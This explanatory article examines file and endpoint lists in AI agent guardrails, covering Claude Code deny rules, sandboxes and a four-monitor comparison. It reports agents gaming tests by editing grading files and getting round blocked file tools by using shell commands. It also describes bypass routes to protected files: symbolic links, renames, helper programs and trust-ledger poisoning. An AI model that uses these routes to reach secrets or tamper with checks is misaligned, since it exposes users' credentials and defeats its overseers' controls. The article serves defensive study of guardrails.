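# Static and adaptive lists of sensitive files and endpoints in guardrails for AI agents

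## How a guardrail decides that a file or address is sensitive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies and individual developers use agents to repair code, query databases and browse the web, which often gives the agents access to things they should leave alone, such as a file of passwords or an internal payment service. A runtime guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds an action before it takes effect. Many guardrails use a static list of file paths and network addresses that count as sensitive, which a person writes before the agent runs and only a person can change. The guardrail compares each proposed action with this list. An adaptive guardrail instead changes what it treats as sensitive or permitted based on what it observes.

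### Where a check can sit

The model in an AI agent requests operations but does not run them. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a contract between the developer's application and the model. The developer specifies which operations exist and what arguments they take. The model emits a structured request for one of them, ordinary code runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model chooses its next step. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's description of its coding agent, uses the term "harness" for the software that supplies the tools and manages what the model reads. When a developer starts Claude Code in a project directory, the agent can access the project's files and run any command the developer could type at the terminal.

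An agent can read a configuration file through the harness's file-reading tool or through its shell tool. With the file-reading tool, a guardrail at the tool call receives the path in a separate field before the file is read. The shell tool's argument is a line of text for the command interpreter, so the guardrail has to work out from that text which files the command will touch. The text might not contain their names, because a program can assemble a file name while it runs. Anthropic warns in its permission documentation that a rule on shell commands covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

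The last place to check is the operating system, which has to open the file or make the connection whichever program makes the request. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the harness checks a command string before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process and all its child processes, even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. For network traffic, a proxy outside the sandbox allows or blocks connections based on the host name the command requested. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, written for the university's own users, notes that the file tools and the shell can both reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

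To find out how much the placement matters, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, counted 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach its effect. They then examined which of these paths are checked under eight designs, ranging from no control to a monitor in the kernel (the core of the operating system). A plain gateway in front of remote tool servers checks one path, and the harness's own permission system checks five. A monitor in the kernel could check 13. Every design outside the kernel misses the same five paths, including anything a process does after the call that started it has ended. However, the kernel receives a file path or an address with no indication of which tool or session it came from, mixed with the traffic of unrelated programs.

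Most of these figures come from analysis of the designs. The test runs exercised four of the 15 paths, and the one kernel control tested missed eight of 15 actions because it had no hook on the channels they used. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as "checked" if it crosses a point where a control could stop it, even if the control then decides wrongly. Lists are used in making that decision.

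An agent may try to access a sensitive file by mistake or because someone has misled it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes the usual way of misleading an agent, which is called prompt injection. An attacker who has no direct contact with the agent plants instructions in a web page or document, and the agent retrieves it while working and follows the instructions as if they came from its user. This is a good reason to keep the guardrail outside the model, since a misled model can't be relied on to restrict its own actions.

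### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every access is half a century old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs, whereas defences of the time mostly kept outsiders out. An agent under prompt injection is in a position close to that user's. The report proposed a reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of authorised references. The list can be pictured as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell contains the subject's privileges for that object, such as reading or writing.

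The panel set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can defeat it. The system must invoke it on every access, and any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

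Anderson compared a real system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, with these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran without this confinement, so the register did not check every access. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

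Work on agents uses the same structure. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends each tool call and computes the state it would lead to. It then either discards that state and reports back to the agent, or runs the tool and commits the change. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lets a guardrail rewrite or escalate an action as well as block it. It also considers that the guardrail may misjudge whether an action breaks the policy, a complication the classical theory could ignore.

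Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism and leave open whether the matrix is right. A monitor can be tamper-proof, present at every access and fully verified, and still allow access to a password file that nobody entered in the matrix. Guardrails for agents also usually list names, whereas the columns of Anderson's matrix stand for the objects themselves.

### One project, three failures

A resource is something an agent can act on, such as a file, directory, database or web service. A name is a string that refers to a resource. Files are named by paths, and services are named by endpoints, which can be host names, IP addresses or URLs. One resource can have several names, and the same name can later refer to a different resource. Some systems build on this distinction, including Landlock, a Linux facility for restricting programs. According to *Landlock LSM* in the Linux kernel documentation,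 Landlock ties access rights to the inode, the kernel's record of the file itself, and leaves filtering the arguments in a program's request to a different facility.

For example, a small team might run a web shop and use an agent to fix bugs in its code. The database password and the payment service key are in `config/secrets.env`. The guardrail has a deny list, which blocks whatever is listed and permits everything else, and its only entry is that path. When the agent tries to read `config/secrets.env`, the path string matches the entry, so the guardrail blocks the read.

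Then a developer adds a symbolic link, a small file that only points to another file and so serves as an alias, or second name, for it. The link lets an old script find the credentials under the name it expects. When the script fails, the agent asks to read the link to find out why. The guardrail allows the read because the link's name is not on the list. The operating system then follows the link to the passwords, so the agent can read them without anyone having attacked the system.

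Some months later the team tidies up and moves the same credentials into `config/app-settings.yaml`, alongside ordinary settings such as the shop's colours and time zone. This is relocation, which means moving, renaming or copying a resource so that the listed name no longer covers it. The list still protects `config/secrets.env`, which no longer contains anything sensitive.

Finally, the shop signs up with a delivery company, and somebody pastes the new access key into `docs/shipping-notes.txt`. This is an error of omission, because the file is now sensitive but nobody has put it on the list.

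Canonicalisation is the standard remedy for aliases. Before comparing a name with the list, the guardrail converts it to one standard form by following links and removing relative steps in the path. A link to `config/secrets.env` then matches the entry for that file. The stage at which the path is resolved matters. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a case study of combined agent defences, pairs a guard with a sandbox. The guard checks the path argument before the harness runs the call, and the sandbox checks the resolved path during execution, so the same read can face two different tests.

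Resolving a path does not expose every alias. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and neither entry is the original, so the guardrail has to compare inodes to find the connection. A link can also change between the check and when the file opens. Network addresses are even harder to match, because a site can use many IP addresses and share each one with many other sites.

Canonicalisation does nothing against relocation or omission. For example, `config/app-settings.yaml` is already in standard form, so canonicalising it returns the same path, which is not on the list.

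In both of these last two cases, the guardrail receives a name that isn't on its list, but the repairs differ. Somebody had correctly identified the credentials as sensitive before they were moved, so a label attached to the resource or its data could have moved with them. Nobody had yet classified the delivery key, so it has to be recognised from its content or from how people and programs use it.

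The team could instead use an allow list, which permits what it names and blocks the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it a design principle to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Mistakes are easier to notice with an allow list. If the team forgets to list a file the agent needs, the guardrail stops a legitimate action (a false block) and somebody soon complains, whereas a file missing from a deny list can leak for months unnoticed. But the agent needs most of the project to do its job, so in practice the team would allow whole directories, including the one that contains `config/app-settings.yaml`.

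Kim and colleagues' grading of agents by their access to sensitive data helps show how general the difficulty is. Agents in the lowest grade have no sensitive data, those in the middle grade have sensitive data that their designers defined in advance, and those in the highest grade, such as coding and web-browsing agents, may encounter arbitrary sensitive data. A static list suits the middle grade, but the web shop uses one for an agent in the highest grade.

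### What a fixed list does well

Static lists are still useful because a person can work out their results by hand. Claude Code, for instance, checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Teams can also keep these settings in version control, where a reviewer can see who added a line and when.

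Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured some of these advantages. They work for Pheo, the company whose guardrail they tested, so they have an interest in the result, though they also publish their failures. The guardrail uses fixed patterns to sort each shell command into one of 33 classes of consequence. This is not quite a list of files, but the same argument applies. The guardrail reads only the command. When they classified 200 commands in two installations with different histories, every verdict matched, so an auditor can replay a decision later without running a model again. The check took a median of 67.6 milliseconds per call, almost all of it spent starting a process; the classification itself took about a millisecond at most. They deliberately kept language models out of the decision because an attacker could write text to manipulate one.

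Taneja and Weber report that their guardrail's verdicts are stable within one release of the software, but that corrections changed some verdicts between releases. They say the guardrail meets Anderson's tamper-proof requirement only in part, because it runs on the agent's machine, where an agent with shell access could alter the configuration that installs it. A static list stored where the agent can write to it has the same weakness.

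The main advantage of a static list over adaptive schemes is that an attacker cannot retrain it. An agent can request `config/secrets.env` any number of times without changing its entry. The list's gaps also persist, so the guardrail in the web shop will keep allowing `config/app-settings.yaml`.

### What an adaptive scheme has to supply

To improve on this, an adaptive scheme needs an observation, a rule for updating on it, and someone with the authority to correct the result. In the web shop, the observation might be that only the deployment script reads `config/app-settings.yaml`, always just before connecting to the database. The rule might be to treat files used this way as sensitive. But the same file also contains the shop's colours, so when the agent has a good reason to change them, a developer must have the authority to overrule the guardrail, and the guardrail must have a way to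 incorporate the correction.

Update rules can be very simple. *RATION* (2026), a risk-based access control system for agents, keeps running totals of what an agent has done. When a call would push a total over a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies that threshold by 1.5 to avoid interrupting repeatedly at the same level of activity. After six interventions, a threshold of 10 has risen above 113. An agent that keeps exceeding the threshold is therefore allowed to do more, whether or not anyone has judged that it should be. *RATION* limits this effect by exempting its explicit constraints and its allow list of tools from the rule, so a call that violates either stays blocked.

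Taneja and Weber supplement their fixed classifier with a trust ledger, which records an agent's track record with each class of action on each resource and is eventually used to let the agent act unattended. They examine the common rule of thumb that ten clean approvals are enough. If a share *p* of such actions is harmful, the chance of seeing ten clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is 0.259. Ten clean approvals therefore cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that one action in four is harmful. By the same formula, an operator who will tolerate one harmful action in twenty needs 59 clean approvals, and one who will tolerate one in a hundred needs 299.

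The calculation assumes that the approved actions are a fair sample of what the agent will do later. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing what the guardrail observes, which is called poisoning, and a longer record is then not much better than a short one. Partly for this reason, the operator does more than supply the risk tolerance from which the ledger derives its thresholds. The ledger uses a fixed list for the 13 most severe of the 33 classes, which never graduate to unattended use, however clean their record.

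## Deny rules for secret files in coding agents

Files such as the web shop's `config/secrets.env` are common because programs usually take their passwords and keys from environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a process when it starts. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes the usual way to set these values on a developer's own machine, which is to load a plain text file named `.env` just before the program runs. The file sits in the project directory, where a coding agent can read it as easily as the source code.

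Telling an agent not to read a secrets file does not reliably work. According to eve.gd, a developer put that instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, but Claude read `.env` anyway. The Register, in *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026), reported that Claude Code also read secrets files that ignore rules were supposed to block. Anthropic now tells users that a `.claudeignore` file has no effect and that its entries belong in deny rules. A written instruction only influences what the model attempts, whereas the harness enforces a deny rule regardless.

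### Writing a rule for .env

In Claude Code, a developer can block reads of `.env` files by adding `Read(.env)` to the deny list in a settings file. The patterns use the same notation as `.gitignore`, which lists files that the version-control program Git should skip. A bare file name matches at any depth below the current directory, so this rule also covers a `.env` in a subfolder. An asterisk extends a rule to variants of the name, and an exclamation mark exempts files from it. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except those named `sample.env`. The exception has no effect if it comes first.

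Anthropic documents how Claude Code interprets deny rules, but a reviewer who reads the list without the manual could easily count an unprotected folder as protected. A pattern that begins with a single slash starts from a directory associated with the settings file, so `Read(/secrets/**)` in a developer's personal settings protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the project's own `secrets` folder. In the sandbox settings, a single slash has its usual meaning, the top of the disk. Claude Code also accepts deny rules such as `Grep(docs/**)`, named after its search tool, but never applies them to searches, because only `Read` and `Edit` rules govern paths.

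A deny rule at any settings level overrides allow rules at every other level. The University of Vermont, for example, tells its users that they cannot re-allow a path that its managed settings deny. However, on a personal machine without managed settings or a company login, a type of extension that Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

### What the rule covers

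Claude Code applies a `Read` deny rule to the Edit and Write tools as well as to Read. It also makes what Anthropic calls a "best-effort attempt" to apply the rule to the search tools, to files the user mentions in a prompt and to the file open in a connected editor. In the shell, the rule covers common programs for displaying and editing text, as long as Claude Code recognises the command and the command names the file.

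When the model requests a path that is a symbolic link, Claude Code checks both that path and the file it resolves to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. A deny rule would therefore block the link that exposed the web shop's passwords, because it resolves to a listed file. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the check approved, so swapping the link after the check doesn't bypass the rule either.

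According to Anthropic, the rule does not stop commands that read the file without naming it, such as a search of a whole directory. It also does not stop scripts or other programs that open the file themselves. Either can happen without ill intent. For example, a large part of a coding agent's job is running the project's own code, which may open `.env` every time it starts.

The actions that a deny rule such as `Read(.env)` blocks also depend on the software version, and they can change several times in a year even if the rule stays the same. Version 2.1.228 added the check on the Write tool, and version 2.1.257 added the check on files redirected into a command. On 15 September 2026, Anthropic withdrew a recent change to how deny rules apply to shell commands, as the developer suwa_nobu noted in *拒否ルールを全部消しても、Claude Code は eval を止めた。守っていたのは別の仕組みだった*.

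Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six coding agents and found that only Claude Code and OpenCode let users write rules for individual paths on the built-in file tools. Cursor has a best-effort block list, and by default its file tools may read and write inside and outside the project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no custom path rules for these tools. It allows everything inside the project, asks before reading outside it and refuses to write outside it.

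### What 290 reports show

The comparison is part of a larger study of how these controls fail. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They removed duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action, which left 290 reports. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports concern 13 agents, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

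The researchers read 100 reports and defined labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and adjusted the definitions as they went. A report could receive several labels.

About half of the reports (147) describe guardrail failures. In 77 of these, the harness refused to let a built-in file tool read, write or delete something, and the agent did it with a shell command instead. In 52, the harness did filter shell commands but misjudged them. In 41, some of which are also counted above, the sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose within its own limits.

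Zhong and colleagues give two reasons why command filters are unreliable. The first is that many commands can have the same effect, so a filter meant to prevent deletion has to recognise every program that can delete a file and every script someone could write to do so. The second is that a single command can have different effects depending on its arguments, its environment and the code it loads. In their example, a routine build command runs a malicious script hidden in one of the project's dependencies, and the script reads the user's private login key. The first problem mainly affects deny lists, because the agent can find a command that nobody listed, and the second affects allow lists, because a permitted command can do something nobody expected.

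In the study's Finding 5, the researchers criticise static lists more broadly, arguing that policies fixed in advance do not suit agents whose need for files depends on the task. They link rigid policies to 130 reports. Loose policies let agents overwrite credential files and change the editor's security settings, while strict ones interrupted work and led some users to switch the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The researchers also describe sandboxes that repeatedly offered to rerun failed commands without protection, until users turned the sandbox off. In 80 reports the agent's actions had automatic approval, in many cases because the user had chosen what developers call "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for permission.

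The reports are good evidence that these failures happen, and they show how. They can't provide a false-allow rate, because people post about failures and not about the reads that a rule handled correctly. The evidence that strictness drives users to disable protection is also weaker than the 130 might suggest, since that figure combines policies that were too strict with policies that were too loose. The Cursor case is a single user's story, but it is believable, because repeated prompts can tempt people to turn protection off.

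### Enforcing the rule on every process

The vendors address the shell problem by moving enforcement into the operating system. NVIDIA's AI Red Team argues in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) that controls in the harness are insufficient because they cannot track a command once it starts another process.

When a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the paths from the permission rules are merged into the sandbox's configuration, so `Read(.env)` also restricts shell commands and every process they start. A script that tries to open the file directly then fails. On Linux, the sandbox can also hide the file from the process. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives the example of a password file in the hidden home directory, where a command that tries to read it reports that the file doesn't exist rather than that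 access was denied. The sandbox doesn't cover the built-in Read tool, so the permission rule is still needed to block reads through that tool.

In October 2026, a developer writing as yakumo_09 informally tested these layers with fake keys (*Claude Codeの.envを読ませない設定がどこまで効くのか試してみた*). The 48 runs covered three settings (no protection, deny rules alone, and deny rules with the sandbox) and four prompts, which ranged from a plain request to display `.env` to a request to find out why a program was failing. With an average of four runs per combination of setting and prompt, the test can show that a route to the file exists but provides little evidence of how often agents take it.

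yakumo_09 counted separately whether a fake key appeared in a tool's output and whether it appeared in the agent's final answer, a distinction that a casual check would miss. Once a key is in the output, it has entered the conversation and gone to the vendor's servers, even if the agent leaves it out of the answer. The failing program is also a realistic case. It reads `.env`, cannot reach its database, and prints an error message containing the whole connection string, including the password. A user who asks only for help with a bug can expose the password this way.

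If the sandbox stops every process from reading `.env`, the program under repair can't read it either, so the agent can't run the program normally. By default, Claude Code lets the model retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user approves, which brings back the prompts that Zhong and colleagues found users trying to escape. Administrators can disable the retry. The sandbox is off by default, and according to lecture slides from UT Austin, the permission rules are the only layer until someone enables it. If an enabled sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without it by default.

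Zhong and colleagues argue that operating-system controls are as rigid as other static policies. Two common tools fix the agent's view of the disk at launch. A third, Landlock, lets a running process add restrictions but never remove them. Their system, YoloFS, is a filesystem that pauses an unforeseen access, shows the user the path, and can save the user's answer as a rule. The list grows as the agent works, but a person still makes each decision. YoloFS also holds changes back until the user reviews them, so it needs to ask about fewer things in advance.

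On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the baseline's 99 per cent success rate with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. This is encouraging for deleted and overwritten files, but secrets are harder to protect because an agent can't undo reading a password. Their protection therefore depends entirely on the user's answer at the prompt. NVIDIA is stricter about remembered answers. It wants approval every time an action breaks the sandbox's limits and considers one approval for many runs inadequate.

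### Write limits and secrets out of reach

NVIDIA's mandatory controls cover network connections and file writes. The operating system should block writes outside the agent's workspace, because files such as shell start-up scripts later run automatically outside the sandbox. An organisation's deny list should protect known sensitive paths even when the user approves the write. The agent's configuration files need protection everywhere, including inside the workspace, and only a person should be able to edit them, directly. Otherwise an agent under prompt injection could rewrite its own deny list. Claude Code already uses its sandbox to block shell commands from writing to its settings files.

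NVIDIA is less strict about reading. It recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the workspace, and its tiered scheme lets the agent read and write most of the workspace without approval. However, NVIDIA notes that the workspace often contains secrets, such as `.env` files with access tokens. Its scheme leaves these files readable unless someone adds a rule for them or removes the secrets.

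NVIDIA also recommends secret injection, in which another component supplies the secret where it is needed and the agent never holds it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement in the cloud version of Claude Code, which keeps Git credentials and signing keys outside the sandbox, so an attacker who controls the code running inside cannot steal them from there.

The arrangement is easier to get wrong on a developer's own machine. A team could delete `.env` and have a password manager pass the values to the program as environment variables, which removes the need for a path rule. But Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands inherit the environment of the process that started them, including credentials. If the team starts Claude Code itself with those variables, the agent can read them, and the secrets have again moved somewhere the deny list doesn't cover.

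One Claude Code setting removes Anthropic's and the cloud providers' credentials from the environment of subprocesses. Another, which the blog Arrange Act Assert recommends as a minimum, blocks named credential files and unsets named environment variables before each sandboxed command. According to Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a third-party guide, a "mask" option gives the command a placeholder credential and inserts the real one at the network proxy. The command can then use the service without holding the real one, though someone still has to name the credentials to protect.

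Apache Magpie uses another method to let an agent use a secret without reading it. It runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox so that the tool can read its access token, while neither the agent nor any sandboxed command can. The agent can't copy the token, but if it is allowed to run the tool, it can still act with the token's authority, so preventing misuse requires other rules.

### Files that nobody listed

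A sandbox enforces whatever list it is given, so in the web shop, the relocated password and the unlisted delivery key would stay readable. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read most of the computer by default, including the files that store keys for cloud services and remote logins. Users can also loosen the list. The University of Vermont notes that a user's permission to read a path overrides a sandbox rule against it, though Anthropic provides a setting that lets administrators prevent this.

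Some built-in protections may miss files created during a session. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* lists files that the company's sandbox runtime write-protects by default, such as scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it also protects these files in repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it builds the deny list once, at launch, so the list may not cover repositories created later.

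Before running the 48 tests, yakumo_09 looked through the files on one Mac and found six plain-text `.env` files, none covered by a deny rule. An editor extension had also created two files. One, `.env.omni`, contained no secrets, but a rule for `.env.*` would block it. The other, `.omni/mcp-token`, contained a real access token, and no pattern based on `.env` would catch it.

The permission system can create a sensitive file. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves an allow rule in a settings file. If the rule records the exact command, the file will also contain any password typed in that command. iTnews reported in November 2026, in *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, that the security firm Apiiro had found 104,185 of these files in public GitHub repositories. About 1% of them (1,122) contained at least one real secret,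 though Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked. Anthropic's Boris Cherny argued that developers had added the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file when creating it. He said his team would look into basic scanning for secrets and into having auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, catch such commands.

Scanning would not require anyone to list the file first, but scanners miss files too. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files, and 215 were flagged by neither.

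## Four monitors tested on renamed and linked files

A deny rule for `.env` can fail in several ways when an agent reaches the file indirectly, and public reports of failures don't show how much a better check would help. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared four monitors on the same 32 attempts to do something forbidden. A monitor here is the part of a guardrail that works out what a proposed action would do. The weakest monitor allowed 24 of the attempts and the strongest allowed none.

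The monitors belong to a design for agents that keep learning after deployment. Qin and colleagues prove that nothing such an agent learns can widen its permissions if the agent can't alter the guardrail and the monitor judges effects correctly. The comparison tests whether the monitors meet the second condition.

### Checking the effect of an action

The agents in these experiments work on ToolGym-GI, a software-repair benchmark. An agent receives a small project with a bug and a failing test, and proposes edits until the test passes. It can write to any file, and it labels each edit with a purpose it chooses. A guardrail that checks these labels against a list of forbidden ones is easy to defeat, because an agent that rewrites the test can label the edit "update value".

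Qin and colleagues' gate classifies an action by the file it touches and ignores the label. Writing to ordinary source code counts as a code fix. Writing to a test, an audit log or a policy file counts as tampering, and reading a file of keys counts as secret access. The operator sets a ceiling, the set of effects the agent may have. In the benchmark, it covers reading ordinary files and fixing code.

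Let *A* be the set of effects that the monitor predicts for an action, *E* the set of its actual effects, and *L* the ceiling. The gate allows the action exactly when *A* ⊆ *L*. A monitor is sound if *E* ⊆ *A* for every action, which guarantees that every allowed action satisfies *E* ⊆ *L*. A false allow can therefore occur only if the action has an effect outside the ceiling that the monitor did not predict.

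Some harmful effects come only from a combination of steps. An operator might let an agent read a secret and also use the network, without wanting the secret to leave the machine. Each step is within the ceiling, and so is the union of their effects. The design therefore includes a separate effect for the flow of secret data to the network, which only the combination has. A list of action names can't record such a flow. The 32 attempts don't test this part of the design, because each aims at a single effect on a file.

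Qin and colleagues also measured how often agents try to tamper when no attacker is involved. They repeatedly told two small open models, Mistral and Qwen, each with about seven billion parameters, that the test was still failing. With no gate, Mistral edited the grading file in 27 per cent of runs and Qwen in 31 per cent. Each model did so in all 12 runs on its hardest group of tasks, though neither ever produced a passing result by cheating. With the gate, no forbidden edit went through.

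### Eight routes to a protected file

The comparison covers four forbidden effects: rewriting the file that grades the agent, reading a secret, changing the policy, and tampering with the audit log. The adversary tries to cause each effect in eight ways. Two use the file's ordinary path, one of them with a harmless label on the action. Another writes the path indirectly, using relative steps. Three go through symbolic links, including a link whose name contains no telltale keyword and a chain of links. One uses a temporary file and a rename, and the last uses a helper program that opens the protected file only when it runs. Without a monitor to block them, all 32 attempts succeed.

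| Monitor | What it examines | Attempts allowed (of 32) | False-allow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or intent blocklist | The action's name or stated purpose | 24 | 0.75 |
| Substring match | Keywords in the text of the action | 16 | 0.50 |
| Static path resolution | The file that the named path leads to before the action runs | 8 | 0.25 |
| Tracing | The path that the program opens as it runs | 0 | 0.00 |

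The blocklist does badly because it compares text that the agent supplies. Keyword matching does better, since a word such as `secrets` may still appear in a path with relative steps. In the web shop, a monitor that matches that word would block `config/secrets.env` whatever purpose the agent gave. But if the old script reads its credentials from `db-login.txt`, the link has that name and the monitor allows the read. The same monitor would also block a harmless documentation page, `docs/secrets-policy.md`. Qin and colleagues give only totals for these two monitors, not the routes each one missed.

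Static path resolution is canonicalisation. It stops six of the eight routes, including all three kinds of link, so it would also catch `db-login.txt`. The monitor misses the rename because the temporary name leads to a harmless file when the monitor checks it. It misses the helper because the action names only the helper, and the protected path appears only once the program is running.

Resolving paths correctly is also difficult. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel described the mistakes his team made while building Janus, a sandbox that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system. An early version resolved paths in a separate program outside the kernel. But two processes can have different starting points for the file system, so the same path can lead the monitor and the monitored program to different files. The team solved this by having the kernel resolve each path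 on behalf of the monitored program. Garfinkel's general advice was to avoid duplicating what the operating system does, because the copy tends to miss unusual cases.

Six current AI coding assistants also mishandled symbolic links, according to *GhostApproval* (July 2026), a report by the cloud-security company Wiz. AWS, Google and Cursor fixed the problem in their assistants, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report. Anthropic rejected it as outside its threat model, and later added that it had shipped a warning about links nine days before receiving the report.

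The tracing monitor checks paths later, resolving each one as the program opens or renames a file, and stops the run at the first forbidden path. Qin and colleagues built a working version and showed that it catches the helper program. By the time the monitor stops the run, the earlier steps have already taken effect. Each was permitted individually, but the project may be left with a half-finished change.

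### Between the check and the use

The static monitor's failures are related to an old problem in computer security, the gap between the time of check and the time of use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a case where a program checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between and invalidate the check. In its example, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file. Both steps take a file name, and the name may refer to a different file the second time. A file handle, which the operating system issues when it opens a file, doesn't have this problem because it keeps referring to the same file.

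In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu listed 224 pairs of file operations that could leave an exploitable gap between checking a file and using it. They also found previously unknown cases in widely used programs, including the text editors vi and emacs.

MITRE points out that links and timing are separate problems. The link in the web shop was there long before the agent asked to read it. Timing matters if the link changes after the check, and Claude Code's file tools guard against this when they open a file. The helper program can get past the monitor even if nothing changes, because the check happens before the monitor can know which file the program will open.

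Agents also create longer gaps, because they often read something in one step and act on it in a later one. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that require at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if a resource changed between an early call and a later one. For example, an agent might check a calendar and then book a slot that somebody else has taken in the meantime. These are possible problems, not successful attacks, but they show how common the pattern is.

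Lilienthal and Hong tried several remedies. An automatic detector that used only tool descriptions found a quarter of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Fusing two calls into one operation cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But another program can still change a file in 0.07 seconds, and MITRE warns that a shorter gap makes an attack harder without fixing the underlying fault.

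*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, finds the same fault in other parts of agent systems. A user may approve a plugin once and never review it again, or a permission may outlast the subtask that needed it. Rashidi also cites a flaw, since repaired, that let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project.

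### How much the rates reveal

The rates in the comparison depend on which routes Qin and colleagues included. If a share *pᵢ* of real attempts uses route *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the monitor misses that route and 0 if it doesn't, the false-allow rate is the sum of *pᵢmᵢ* over all routes. For static path resolution, this is the combined share of the rename and the helper. The test weights all eight routes equally, so missing those two gives the reported rate of 0.25.

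That share could be very different in practice. An agent that edits files only through its built-in tools may rarely use either route. But a static monitor can't distinguish a project that loads its own `.env` from the helper program, so a false-allow rate well above 0.25 is plausible for secrets in a project directory. The order of the four monitors is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, at least for these routes, because each successive monitor has more information about the file the program actually reaches.

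The 32 attempts also provide less evidence than 32 independent ones would. Each monitor scored the same on all four effects, so the choice of target apparently made no difference, and the test amounts to eight observations repeated four times. If the eight routes were a random sample of all possible routes, a monitor that caught all eight could still miss up to 31 per cent of routes, at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. They are not a random sample, so even this limit doesn't strictly apply, and a ninth route could get past the tracing monitor without contradicting anything in the paper.

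Rashidi criticises the whole field because the papers on isolation and access control in the review report how well their defences did against attacks that the same researchers had designed. Results on material from real use can be much worse. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 command deny lists from GitHub that found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists cover shell commands, so the figures don't carry over to lists of files, but they are a reason to be careful with a rate of zero on a test that the designers wrote themselves.

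The comparison also omits permitted actions, so a monitor that blocked everything the agent did would score 0.00 too. The only evidence on false blocks comes from the repair tasks, and it is fairly encouraging. On one group of tasks, Qwen reached the legitimate fix in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. A gate that often refused ordinary edits would probably have lowered the number of successful runs with the gate.

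### Files opened by other processes

The tracing monitor detects only files that its own process opens. If the web shop's agent runs the test suite as a separate process, and the suite reads `config/secrets.env`, the tracer misses it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose extending the tracer with ptrace or seccomp, two Linux facilities for following or filtering a program's requests to the kernel. Garfinkel's experience suggests caution about ptrace. The Janus team started with it, found it a poor basis for a sandbox, and wrote a kernel module to replace it.

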